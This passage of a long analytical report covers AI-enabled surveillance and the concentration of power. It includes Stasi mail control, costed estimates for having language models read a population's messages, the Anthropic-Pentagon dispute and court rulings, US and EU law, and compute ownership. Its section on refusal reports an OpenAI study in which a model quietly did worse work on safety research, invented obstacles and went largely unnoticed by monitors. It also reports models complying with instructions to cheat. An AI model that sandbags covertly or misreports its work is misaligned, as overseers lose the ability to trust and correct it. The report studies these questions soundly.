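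People who obey illegal orders also risk prison. In September 2026 a Seoul court sentenced five former commanders to nine to 18 years in prison for their part in the martial law plot (The Korea Times, *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles*, 2026). A South Korean officer who gets such an order in future will remember that. The threat of prison can't deter a drone, though a court could still jail the person who sent it.

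### How many people it took to watch East Germany

The more people a ruler needs, the more chances there are for somebody to refuse, leak or stall. East Germany depended on a secret police, the Stasi, that by 1988 had 91,015 full-time staff and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, according to BStU, the authority that kept the Stasi's files. The historian Katja Hoyer puts the full-time staff at one officer for every 180 East Germans, which implies a population of about 16.4 million. Including the collaborators, there was one watcher for every 59 people.

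A country of 250 million people with the same ratios would need about 1.4 million officers and 2.9 million informers. Some might serve willingly. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) describes research which found that political ideology was the main motive of Stasi informers.

Hoyer also notes that the Gestapo had only about one officer for every 10,000 citizens. The size of a secret police force is therefore a poor guide to how much terror it can cause, and a government that mostly wants people to be afraid may not need to read everyone's letters.

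The Stasi did want to read letters, and the way it did so is a useful comparison for AI. The post office had to hand over all its mail. Stasi staff in postal uniforms worked in hidden rooms at the country's 15 sorting offices, where they filtered every letter by set criteria, according to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of the agency's records. They took a closer look at international mail, for example, and at letters to and from East Berlin. Museum für Kommunikation Frankfurt's *Postkontrolle* explains what happened next:

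1. Staff opened the chosen letters with steam or in an automated machine.
2. They assessed the contents, copied some letters and kept others, including letters to Western media.
3. They resealed most of them and returned them to the post office, all within 12 hours. If a letter took much longer, they made the postmark illegible.
4. If they wanted to know who had written a letter, they compared handwriting. The writer could then face questioning, and sometimes arrest.

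Even with all these people, the Stasi had to choose which letters to open. A language model could remove the need to choose.

### What it would cost to read everything

Suppose 250 million adults each write 1,500 tokens a day in messages, emails and posts. A token is a short piece of text, averaging about three quarters of an English word, so this is around 1,100 words each. Together they write 375 billion tokens a day. At $0.10 per million tokens, a model could read all of it for $37,500 a day.

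Small models have been available at about that price, while the most capable ones cost many times more. The table shows how far the price could rise.

| Price per million tokens | Cost per day | Cost per year | Cost per adult per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $37,500 | $14 million | 5 cents |
| $1 | $375,000 | $137 million | 55 cents |
| $10 | $3.75 million | $1.4 billion | $5.48 |

A person who reads 250 words a minute would need about four and a half minutes to read one adult's daily output. Reading every adult's would take around 2.3 million people working eight hours a day, every day of the year. Even at $10,000 a year each, they would cost $23 billion a year, 17 times the highest figure in the table.

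The calculation leaves out some of the cost of running the model, which also has to read its instructions and write a verdict. It also needs earlier messages to interpret one such as "same place tomorrow." If the model reread each person's last 30 days of messages every day, the cost at the lowest price would rise from $14 million to about $410 million a year, which many governments could still afford.

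It also leaves out most of what made the Stasi's system work. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, comprehensive control of letters was possible only because the ruling party controlled the ministry that ran the post. A government today needs similar control over the companies that carry people's messages, which China largely has and many governments don't. End-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender's and recipient's devices read a message, is another obstacle. The police can get around it by searching phones or banning the apps, but that again means sending officers or fighting with companies.

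Someone then has to deal with the results. If the model flagged one adult in 1,000 each day, it would produce 250,000 alerts a day. Spending an hour on each would take more than 31,000 officers, not counting home visits. A second model could do part of this checking, but it would repeat some of the first model's mistakes if it used the same file.

Video is much more expensive. In 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated the cost of having a model look at footage from all of America's surveillance cameras. He assumed 100 million cameras, one frame every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per frame and a price of $0.10 per million tokens. That comes to roughly $30 billion a year, more than 2,000 times the cost of reading the text at the same price. A police force would probably do better with a different design. Ordinary facial recognition can compare faces with a list without using a language model,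 and the expensive model could look only at frames where something has happened. A tenfold fall in the price of tokens would also reduce Patel's estimate to roughly $3 billion.

AI has made reading surveillance material much less work, but reading was only part of the Stasi's work in East Germany. The Stasi did not fall for lack of information. Its files were still inside when citizens occupied its Erfurt office on 4 December 1989 and stormed its Berlin headquarters six weeks later.

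### From watching to enforcing

By late 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out a series of steps on their own) can do much of the office work of repression. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), the evaluator METR reported that public models could complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, with a 50 per cent success rate. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, so a government that wants to link its databases or build a tool that sorts posts by political content needs fewer programmers than it did two years ago.

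This matters because programmers can refuse orders and leak information. Forethought argues that AI could develop weapons without human workers who might become whistleblowers. The same seems at least as true of surveillance software, which doesn't need a factory. Legal staff may be replaceable too. Colonel Yoon Bi-na's commander had to listen to seven lawyers who told him he was wrong. With a compliant model, a commander could have had a memo defending his position in a minute.

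A success rate of 50 per cent is only a partial safeguard. A system that fails half the time could not run a prison, but officials could still use it to draft code or reports, because they can discard the failures.

Physical force is much less automated. Drones can film a crowd, follow a car and, in war, kill people, usually with a human involved in the decisions. But no police force can send machines to search a flat, arrest whoever lives there and guard them afterwards. Forethought cites the writer Benjamin Todd's estimate that a humanoid robot cost about $18 an hour to run in 2025, and that mass production could bring this below $1. If those figures are right, money isn't the main obstacle. Forethought accepts that robots would need significant technical progress to match people at every task, and an arrest is a hard task because the person may resist.

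A ruler can benefit from replacing only some of the people who might refuse orders. Chinese police departments hired fewer officers after buying facial recognition. If better targeting reduces the number of men a government needs from 100,000 to 10,000, it can pick the most loyal and pay them well. It can also replace reluctant people with other people, as Iran did when it used foreign militias in January 2026.

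On the other hand, those who remain may gain leverage. The commander of a small guard unit that the ruler can't do without is well placed to overthrow him, because a small group can coordinate more easily than a hundred thousand soldiers. The same is true of the engineers who maintain the system. Partial automation probably protects a ruler better against crowds than against his inner circle, which Caplan also saw as the danger to a totalitarian regime.

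### Whether AI systems would refuse

An AI that replaces a soldier or lawyer might also refuse some orders, as a person might. Some AI companies want this. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic says that people who seized power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate. It asks Claude to see itself as one of those "many hands" and to refuse to help with such a seizure, even if Anthropic asks. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining it by a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still check it, and whether they are acting openly. Helping a group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is one of a few things Claude must never do, whatever the argument for it.

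In its equivalent document, the Model Spec, OpenAI commits to never letting people use its models for persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode participation in civic life. Both documents are close to Forethought's 2025 recommendation that developers add rules against helping with coups to their model specifications.

A written rule doesn't guarantee how every model will behave. Anthropic's constitution covers the models it offers to the general public, and the company acknowledges that it also trains some specialised models that don't fully fit it. A model can also break rules that do apply to it. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), by Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, compared how people and AI models responded when told to cheat for money, for example by misreporting the roll of a die. Most human agents refused to cheat fully, while the models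 mostly complied. Those models are now old, and lying about a die roll is very different from helping with a coup, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model will refuse as readily as a person.

AI systems do refuse some requests. ChatGPT declined to plan a smear campaign against Japan's future prime minister for a user linked to Chinese law enforcement. That was an easy case because the user had described what he wanted. A cautious plotter would divide the work into requests that look harmless, such as an address, a flight clearance or a rota of guards. This can work on people too. In the main South Korean trial, the judges acquitted two officers because there was too little evidence that they had known the purpose of the plan.

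A plotter with a private copy of a model can also try a hundred versions of the same request, delete the record each time and use whichever one worked. He can't do this with a colonel, who may report a suspicious proposal.

### Safeguard or danger

OpenAI found a stranger kind of refusal in 2026, when its staff noticed that a model called GPT-6 Astra sometimes abandoned working solutions and invented obstacles while helping with safety research. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes a test with matched coding tasks. The model completed about 16 per cent of the graded items when the instructions presented the work as research to make AI more capable, and about 10 per cent when they presented similar work as safety research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

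The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved things like teaching other models to evade monitoring. OpenAI accepted that openly refusing many of the tasks would arguably have been right. Instead, the model did worse work without saying so, and the company's monitors mostly missed it. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards good results, but OpenAI couldn't find the exact cause.

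This might encourage someone worried about coups, because a model that quietly does bad work for a dictator is doing roughly what the soldiers in the convenience store did. But OpenAI's model did bad work for safety researchers who were trying to make AI easier to control. Nobody chose this behaviour or can be sure where else it will appear. A model could also do bad work for a hospital or an honest election office because it misunderstood what they were doing.

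The main disagreement about refusal by AI is between people who fear human tyrants and people who fear misaligned AI. The first group wants a model that will refuse some orders, even from its legal owner. The second wants developers to be able to correct a model or shut it down, and worries that a model with a habit of resisting people it considers illegitimate may one day consider its own developers illegitimate too. Defenders of state use also object that a model that overrules an elected government is taking a decision that belongs to voters.

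Much of the conflict goes away if the model may do no more than decline, and must do so openly. Anthropic takes roughly this position, saying that Claude can act as a conscientious objector but should not lie, sabotage the work or resist being shut down. If a model declines wrongly, people can see this and do the task themselves or use something else. Colonel Yoon Bi-na also declined openly when she told her commander that the seizure would be illegal, rather than pretending to help while secretly obstructing it.

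Open refusal also gives up some protection, because a plotter who knows that his model has refused can look for another. Stalling, as the soldiers at the convenience store did, gives him less warning. But covert resistance is probably more acceptable from soldiers than from software, because soldiers can explain themselves afterwards, as one of the officers in Seoul did at the impeachment trial. OpenAI has the model, its training records and its written reasoning, but still doesn't know exactly why the model behaved as it did.

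Copies of a model also tend to make the same choice. In Seoul one army corps stayed at home and others went. If one model had advised them all, they would probably all have stayed or all have gone. Filan suggested on AXRP that a coup would be harder to start if AI systems were as diverse as people are. That is a reason for an army to buy from several suppliers, though suppliers who train on similar data may produce models with similar blind spots.

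### Models that anyone can change

All of this assumes the ruler uses a model that somebody else controls. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse a customer, watch for suspicious requests and close accounts. It can't do any of this once someone has downloaded an open-weight model. Whoever downloads the model can train it further until it stops refusing, which takes far less data and computing power than building one. The police-linked user whose request ChatGPT refused also mentioned experiments with DeepSeek and Qwen, which are both open-weight.

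Refusal by the leading commercial models is therefore most useful when a plotter needs the best system, perhaps to outwit an opposition that has good AI of its own or to break into well-defended military networks. It does little to protect people from the kind of surveillance in the cost calculation above. Sorting messages by political content is easy for a language model, and a government that had downloaded a suitable model could keep using it for years, whatever rules its developer later adopted.

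## Do laws, courts and company rules restrain democratic governments?

A government that wants the best commercial model, rather than one it can download and alter, has to agree on terms with the company that owns it. In early 2026, the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) and Anthropic failed to do so. Their dispute is the best test so far of whether a company's rules can limit what a democratic government does with AI, and of how courts will respond when the government retaliates.

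### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The two sides agree on most of the facts, which Judge Rita Lin set out in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use it to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and fire without a human decision. For a long time, nobody in government treated these limits as a security problem. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

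The limits were set only by contract and, apart from any refusals by Claude itself, depended on officials complying with it. Anthropic can't see what the Pentagon asks Claude, and can't alter a model or shut it down once the Pentagon has installed it. The government version records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitoring can't block anything.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Dario Amodei replied that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address, and that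 Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a "supply chain risk", which would treat it as a danger to national security, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to get Claude without the restrictions. The Act lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs.

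Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone who does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic.

On 2 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, signed the memo that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat. On the morning of 4 March, the day the formal letter arrived, he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here". According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, Central Command was still using Claude to identify targets during the strikes on Iran that March, because it was too deeply built into classified systems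 to remove.

### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
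| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Lin held that Congress had aimed § 3252 at covert acts such as hacking, and that a supplier who argues openly about a contract is not an adversary. The government had first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off in the middle of an operation. It later argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin replied that many suppliers could do that if they wanted to, and that the government's only remaining ground was its distrust of a company that had publicly criticised it. She wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", and concluded that the designation and both bans were retaliation for protected speech.

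The D.C. Circuit majority was concerned that Claude might not work when the government needed it. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that these had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once, and that a disagreement about an overseas military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his worry about AI models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. The majority thought it was for the President and the Secretary to decide "how best to balance the competing risks", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

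The incidents look less serious in Lin's account. The Centers for Disease Control had trouble in 2025 because it was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. An unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned how the military was using Claude in the overseas operation, but took no action. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

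A military buyer is right to care whether a product will refuse an order, even if nobody means any harm. That is a good reason to buy something else, but it is harder to see why it makes the seller a potential saboteur. Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the majority, called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other such model, so the argument would apply equally to the companies that replaced Anthropic.

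Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the definition of a supply chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In May, she had said she could not see "any evidence of maliciousness", Law&Crime reported. She also called the Pentagon's action "spectacular overreach", according to Whitford (2026), in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, makes a related criticism, that the majority relied on a dictionary for key terms when Congress's own statements point to a different kind of threat.

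The difference between "an adversary" and "any person" helps explain why the courts disagreed about the label, but not why they disagreed about free speech. Katsas found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential, not for its views on regulation. Lin was also judging the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, which look much more like punishment. The government didn't defend the order to contractors and conceded that no statute authorised it.

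Neither ruling cancels the other, so Anthropic can't supply the Pentagon, but other agencies can use Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided whether to rehear it by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings in favour of the executive.

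### What the case leaves open about surveillance

Neither court decided whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans, and neither found that the Pentagon had done so or planned to. An official can object to a supplier's restriction without wanting to do what it forbids. The America First Policy Institute, the only outside group that filed a brief in Washington supporting the government, objects to "a private veto over lawful operations" in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. This is the argument from democratic authority.

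Still, if mass surveillance of Americans were clearly illegal, the Pentagon would have given up very little by promising not to do it. Its refusal suggests either that officials thought some of what Anthropic meant by "mass surveillance" was lawful, or that they didn't trust Anthropic to interpret the phrase. There is some evidence for the second explanation, since Michael complained that Anthropic had suggested the Pentagon could call it in real time to ask for exceptions.

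A complete victory for Anthropic wouldn't have changed what the Pentagon can do with AI, because Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier. MeriTalk reported that by June the Pentagon had completed about two thirds of its move to other companies and was installing OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini on classified networks. Under the "any lawful use" standard, Americans' protection depends mostly on what the law forbids.

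### What American law allows

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that it generally requires police to get a warrant before making a phone company hand over a week of a customer's location records. The Court did not address records that the government buys. Phone apps collect similar location data, and brokers sell it to anyone who pays, including federal agencies. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for such purchases.

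Advisers to the Director of National Intelligence warned in a report declassified in 2023 that an agency could use commercial data to identify everyone who attended a protest. They also thought the data was valuable for intelligence and did not recommend giving it up. The same year, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that immigration and border agencies had bought phone location data without completing the privacy assessments the law requires.

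A mass of purchased records is of little use to an agency until someone connects them. Agencies used to need analysts to work out that a phone, a shopping account and an anonymous social media profile belonged to the same person. A language model can do much of this work, and the law treats the linked records no differently from the separate ones.

Reform has been slow. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to get, but the Senate never voted on it. The law has also lagged behind licence-plate cameras. A driver has little claim to privacy in a plate that everyone can see, but it is less clear whether that reasoning covers months of readings from thousands of cameras. New Hampshire makes police delete most readings within three minutes, while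 other states set no limit. Informal sharing through Flock's camera network helps federal agencies get around the stricter state rules. In October 2026, Cavedon and Bondank-Harmon argued in *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance* that Flock's system could track dissenters and that the law still hadn't caught up.

### What federal agencies are doing

The clearest documented uses at home are in immigration enforcement. The Department of Homeland Security's inventory of its AI systems, published in January 2026, includes Mobile Fortify, a phone app that officers use to photograph someone's face and search for it in government databases. The supplier is NEC, whose software London's police also use. Illinois and Chicago alleged in a lawsuit the same month that officers had used the app more than 100,000 times. According to an internal document that the news site 404 Media obtained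 in 2025, people can't refuse a scan, and the government keeps the photographs for 15 years, including those of citizens.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) also agreed in April 2025 to pay the software company Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system to help it decide whom to deport first and track who has left. As with procurement records from China, the contract is good evidence of what ICE wanted but weaker evidence of how well the system works.

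These systems identify and sort people, including some citizens. That is institutional AI control in a democracy, whether or not the immigration policy is justified. But it isn't evidence that the government is using AI to suppress its political opponents.

In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (2026), the journalist James Ball imagines how that could happen. In his scenario, ICE agents arrive in another Democratic city and residents begin to organise. Agencies have legally bought bulk data and use it to identify the people behind anonymous accounts. The FBI has spent months running hundreds of AI personas, which talk their way into private group chats and collect names, plans and meeting places. By the time people protest, police have loaded their faces into recognition systems and are ready to make mass arrests.

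None of this has happened, and Ball calls it "a near-future hypothetical". But he claims, based partly on months of conversations with police, former intelligence agents and people at AI companies, that all the necessary technology exists and is in widespread use. That is broadly true of facial recognition, plate cameras and models that can combine records. The AI infiltrators are the most speculative part, since he doesn't show that any agency has run such a network. He also writes that peaceful protest would then become "impossible", which goes well beyond the evidence from China. Police there have far fewer legal limits, yet they appear to have reduced unrest without ending it.

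Ball is more convincing about why earlier warnings came to little. When Edward Snowden revealed the National Security Agency's mass collection of data in 2013, the agency struggled to name any successes. Its best example was detecting one $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group. It had collected far more data than it could analyse. The shortage of analysts protected people in practice, though not in law, and AI is removing that protection.

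### What the European Union has banned

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, includes three bans that bear directly on the control of populations. The table gives the main exceptions.

| Banned | Still legal |
|---|---|
| Scoring people on their behaviour or character, if this leads to disproportionate treatment or to harm in an unrelated part of life | Scoring for a specific, related purpose, such as checking a benefit claim for fraud |
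| Predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits | Helping officers assess someone whom objective facts already link to a crime |
| Live facial recognition and other real-time biometric identification by police in public places | Searching for missing people and certain victims, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in listed serious crimes |

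A country that wants to use the exceptions for live identification must first pass its own law. A judge or an independent authority must then approve each use, although in an emergency police can start first and apply within 24 hours. These rules are much stricter than Britain's. Police in London use camera vans to look for people wanted for ordinary theft, which is not on the Act's list of serious crimes.

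The other bans have wider gaps. A police force that adds one solid fact to a personality profile is no longer relying "solely" on the profile. The Act also doesn't apply to systems that a government uses exclusively for national security, defence or military purposes, and governments have often described protesters as a threat to national security.

The most important gap for protesters may be that the ban covers live identification, including identification after a short delay, but not a search through recorded footage days later. Hungary, for example, has a law on identifying people at Pride. Police who scanned the march live to fine people for attending would seem to break the Act, because the offence is far too minor. If they took photographs and searched them the following week, the ban would not apply.

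The Act instead classes searches of recorded footage as "high-risk", along with many other police systems and the assessment of benefit claims. The rules for this category require human oversight, accuracy testing and, for many searches of recorded footage, approval from a judge or another authority. These rules are not yet in force because the EU postponed them in July 2026 through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in the National Law Review. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until the policing rules apply, a European who wants to challenge such a search has to rely on older privacy and data protection laws.

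### What company rules cover

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's expulsion. Its published terms allow all lawful purposes but rule out mass domestic surveillance. After criticism, OpenAI added that the Pentagon would not intentionally use its models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from brokers. On paper, this rules out a use of purchased data that Congress has not prohibited.

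In a memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", but he was not a neutral judge, since he had just lost the business to OpenAI. OpenAI's arrangement has one practical advantage because the company runs the models in the cloud with its own safety systems, whereas Anthropic had no way to check on its customer. But its wording is weaker. "Intentionally" could leave room for data about Americans that an agency collects while looking for something else, and the government's own lawyers will usually decide first what is lawful.

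If OpenAI's terms mean what they appear to, the Pentagon accepted roughly the same limit on surveillance from OpenAI that it had refused from Anthropic. This supports Lin's view that the quarrel was largely about Anthropic's public defiance. It also suggests that a company can get such a limit if it lets the government present it as government policy.

The values developers train into their models are another kind of company rule. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec both prohibit models from helping with some abuses of power. Lawfare points out that AI company employees write most of these documents, with some outside consultation, so nobody elected the people who decide when a model should regard a government as illegitimate. The D.C. Circuit's ruling may discourage such rules. Katsas counted the restrictions in Claude's training as part of the case against Anthropic, and a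 company that wants military contracts now has a reason to train a more obedient model.

The companies' formal safety frameworks hardly address the problem. These documents set out which dangerous abilities a developer will test for and what precautions it will take if it finds them. At the end of 2025, the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind covered dangers such as help with biological weapons and the automation of AI research. None set a threshold for helping a government, or the company's own executives, to concentrate power. Google DeepMind came closest with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Precautions against automated AI research could also help, since Forethought thinks a company coup would probably depend on such automation. But the frameworks mainly protect against outsiders and misbehaving models, and they leave company leaders in control of the safeguards.

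### Which checks have held

Courts have limited presidential power by protecting Anthropic from the broadest measures against it. Judge Lin suspended the president's ban and the order to contractors within a month and later struck them down. The government appealed against her first order but did not ask for an emergency stay, and agencies were soon discussing Anthropic's newer Mythos model with the company.

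Courts have deferred more to the government on military matters. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon gets AI during a war. Judges who reason this way will probably intervene least in national security work, where surveillance is also hardest for outsiders to see.

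The checks inside the government failed. Under § 3252, Hegseth had to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they wouldn't work. He sent six identical letters to congressional committees without that explanation, and Congress did not ask for it. The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract.

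Anthropic never accepted Hegseth's terms, and he never carried out his threat to compel the company. But the Pentagon went to other suppliers, and Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, a loss that a smaller company might not survive.

Ordinary people are much less able to challenge the government in court than Anthropic, which knew what the government had done to it and could afford to sue in two courts at once. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and activists who brought it couldn't show that the government was certain to intercept their communications. Someone whose location history an agency has bought from a broker usually won't find out, and so has no basis to sue.

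## Will the strongest AI stay in few hands, and could its holders keep power for good?

The Pentagon could expel Anthropic because OpenAI and Google were ready to replace it. If only one company had been able to build such a model, the Pentagon would have had to accept that company's terms or take the company over. Many checks on power therefore depend on how many organisations have the strongest AI, and on whether a group that pulled ahead could keep its lead.

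### Who owns the chips

Advanced AI runs on huge numbers of specialised chips, and a few companies own most of them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google is the largest owner, with around 25 per cent of the computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. Stead and Hobbs attribute over two thirds to Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate because it would leave Meta and Oracle with only about 4 per cent between them.

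Even fewer companies make the chips. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia had 83 per cent of the market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced semiconductors.

The United States has received 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10 per cent, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025. The two figures for China don't necessarily conflict, because a chip can be in one country and belong to a company from another.

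The companies with the best AI models often don't own the computers that run them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs. OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Anthropic gets its computing power mainly from Amazon and from Google, which also develops competing models. Relying on rented computers gives data centre owners some power over developers.

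Shares of computing power could change quickly. Bogaart and colleagues report that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total grows at the same rate, about 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power is always less than a year old. A company that stopped buying would therefore soon fall behind, but the five largest owners have bought faster than everyone else.

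### How far behind the open models are

A few people would find it harder to monopolise AI if anyone could download a model almost as good as the best. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests and looked for the day when a publicly available closed model first matched that score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

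These figures depend somewhat on the day they are measured. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its developer released it in November, and the gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. The gap at release also shows no clear trend. Two earlier models, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1, were 71 and 130 days behind when they were released.

Open-weight models lag further behind the frontier in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months in October 2026, compared with an average of four months for general ability earlier in the year. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

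The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lag by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare for tests they have seen, so Raschka's three-month figure may be too low.

All these estimates compare released models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case open models would be even further behind what the companies' own staff can use. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to selected organisations in April 2026, is the best-known case of a company withholding a model because of its capabilities. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models were making such restrictions pointless. This was premature by Epoch AI's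 measure, since a lag of six to seven months in October means that the best open-weight model had only just matched the closed models of March or April.

Still, restrictions like this seem to delay the spread of a capability by months rather than years. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but that had not yet reached users. The researchers couldn't get it to do the same with Chrome.

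A small country can download Kimi K3.1 Pro for free, but it doesn't have the chips to run a million copies. If power comes from having a huge AI workforce, as 80,000 Hours expects, the sevenfold difference in chips between the United States and China may matter more than a three-month lag.

Open models also depend on companies that spend a lot of money building them and then give them away. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) describes the long-term prospects of open models as "more of an economics question rather than an ability one". If those companies stopped releasing models, people could keep the ones they had, but these would soon be out of date.

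### Who controls the companies

Anthropic disclosed its voting structure in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October 2026, before its first sale of shares to the public. The seven co-founders will own a company that holds a single special share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on most matters put to shareholders. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company.

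The public can buy shares but can't outvote the founders. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes two limits on this control. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the special share's votes split in the same proportions as those of public shareholders. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders still at the company. So no founder can use it alone, and it can't outlast the founders, though the trust has no end date.

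It is less clear who would win a dispute between the founders and the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders could overrule the trust with the employees' support. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety.

Founders who don't have to please shareholders can turn down a profitable but dangerous contract, but the same protection would help them if they behaved badly. According to Lichtenberg, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, which can give founders this protection. Access to the models can also give people control, whatever votes they hold. An executive who can secretly change how a model behaves may have more practical power than a trustee who meets the board a few times a year, which is why Forethought's recommendations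 focus on access.

### What a three-month lead is worth

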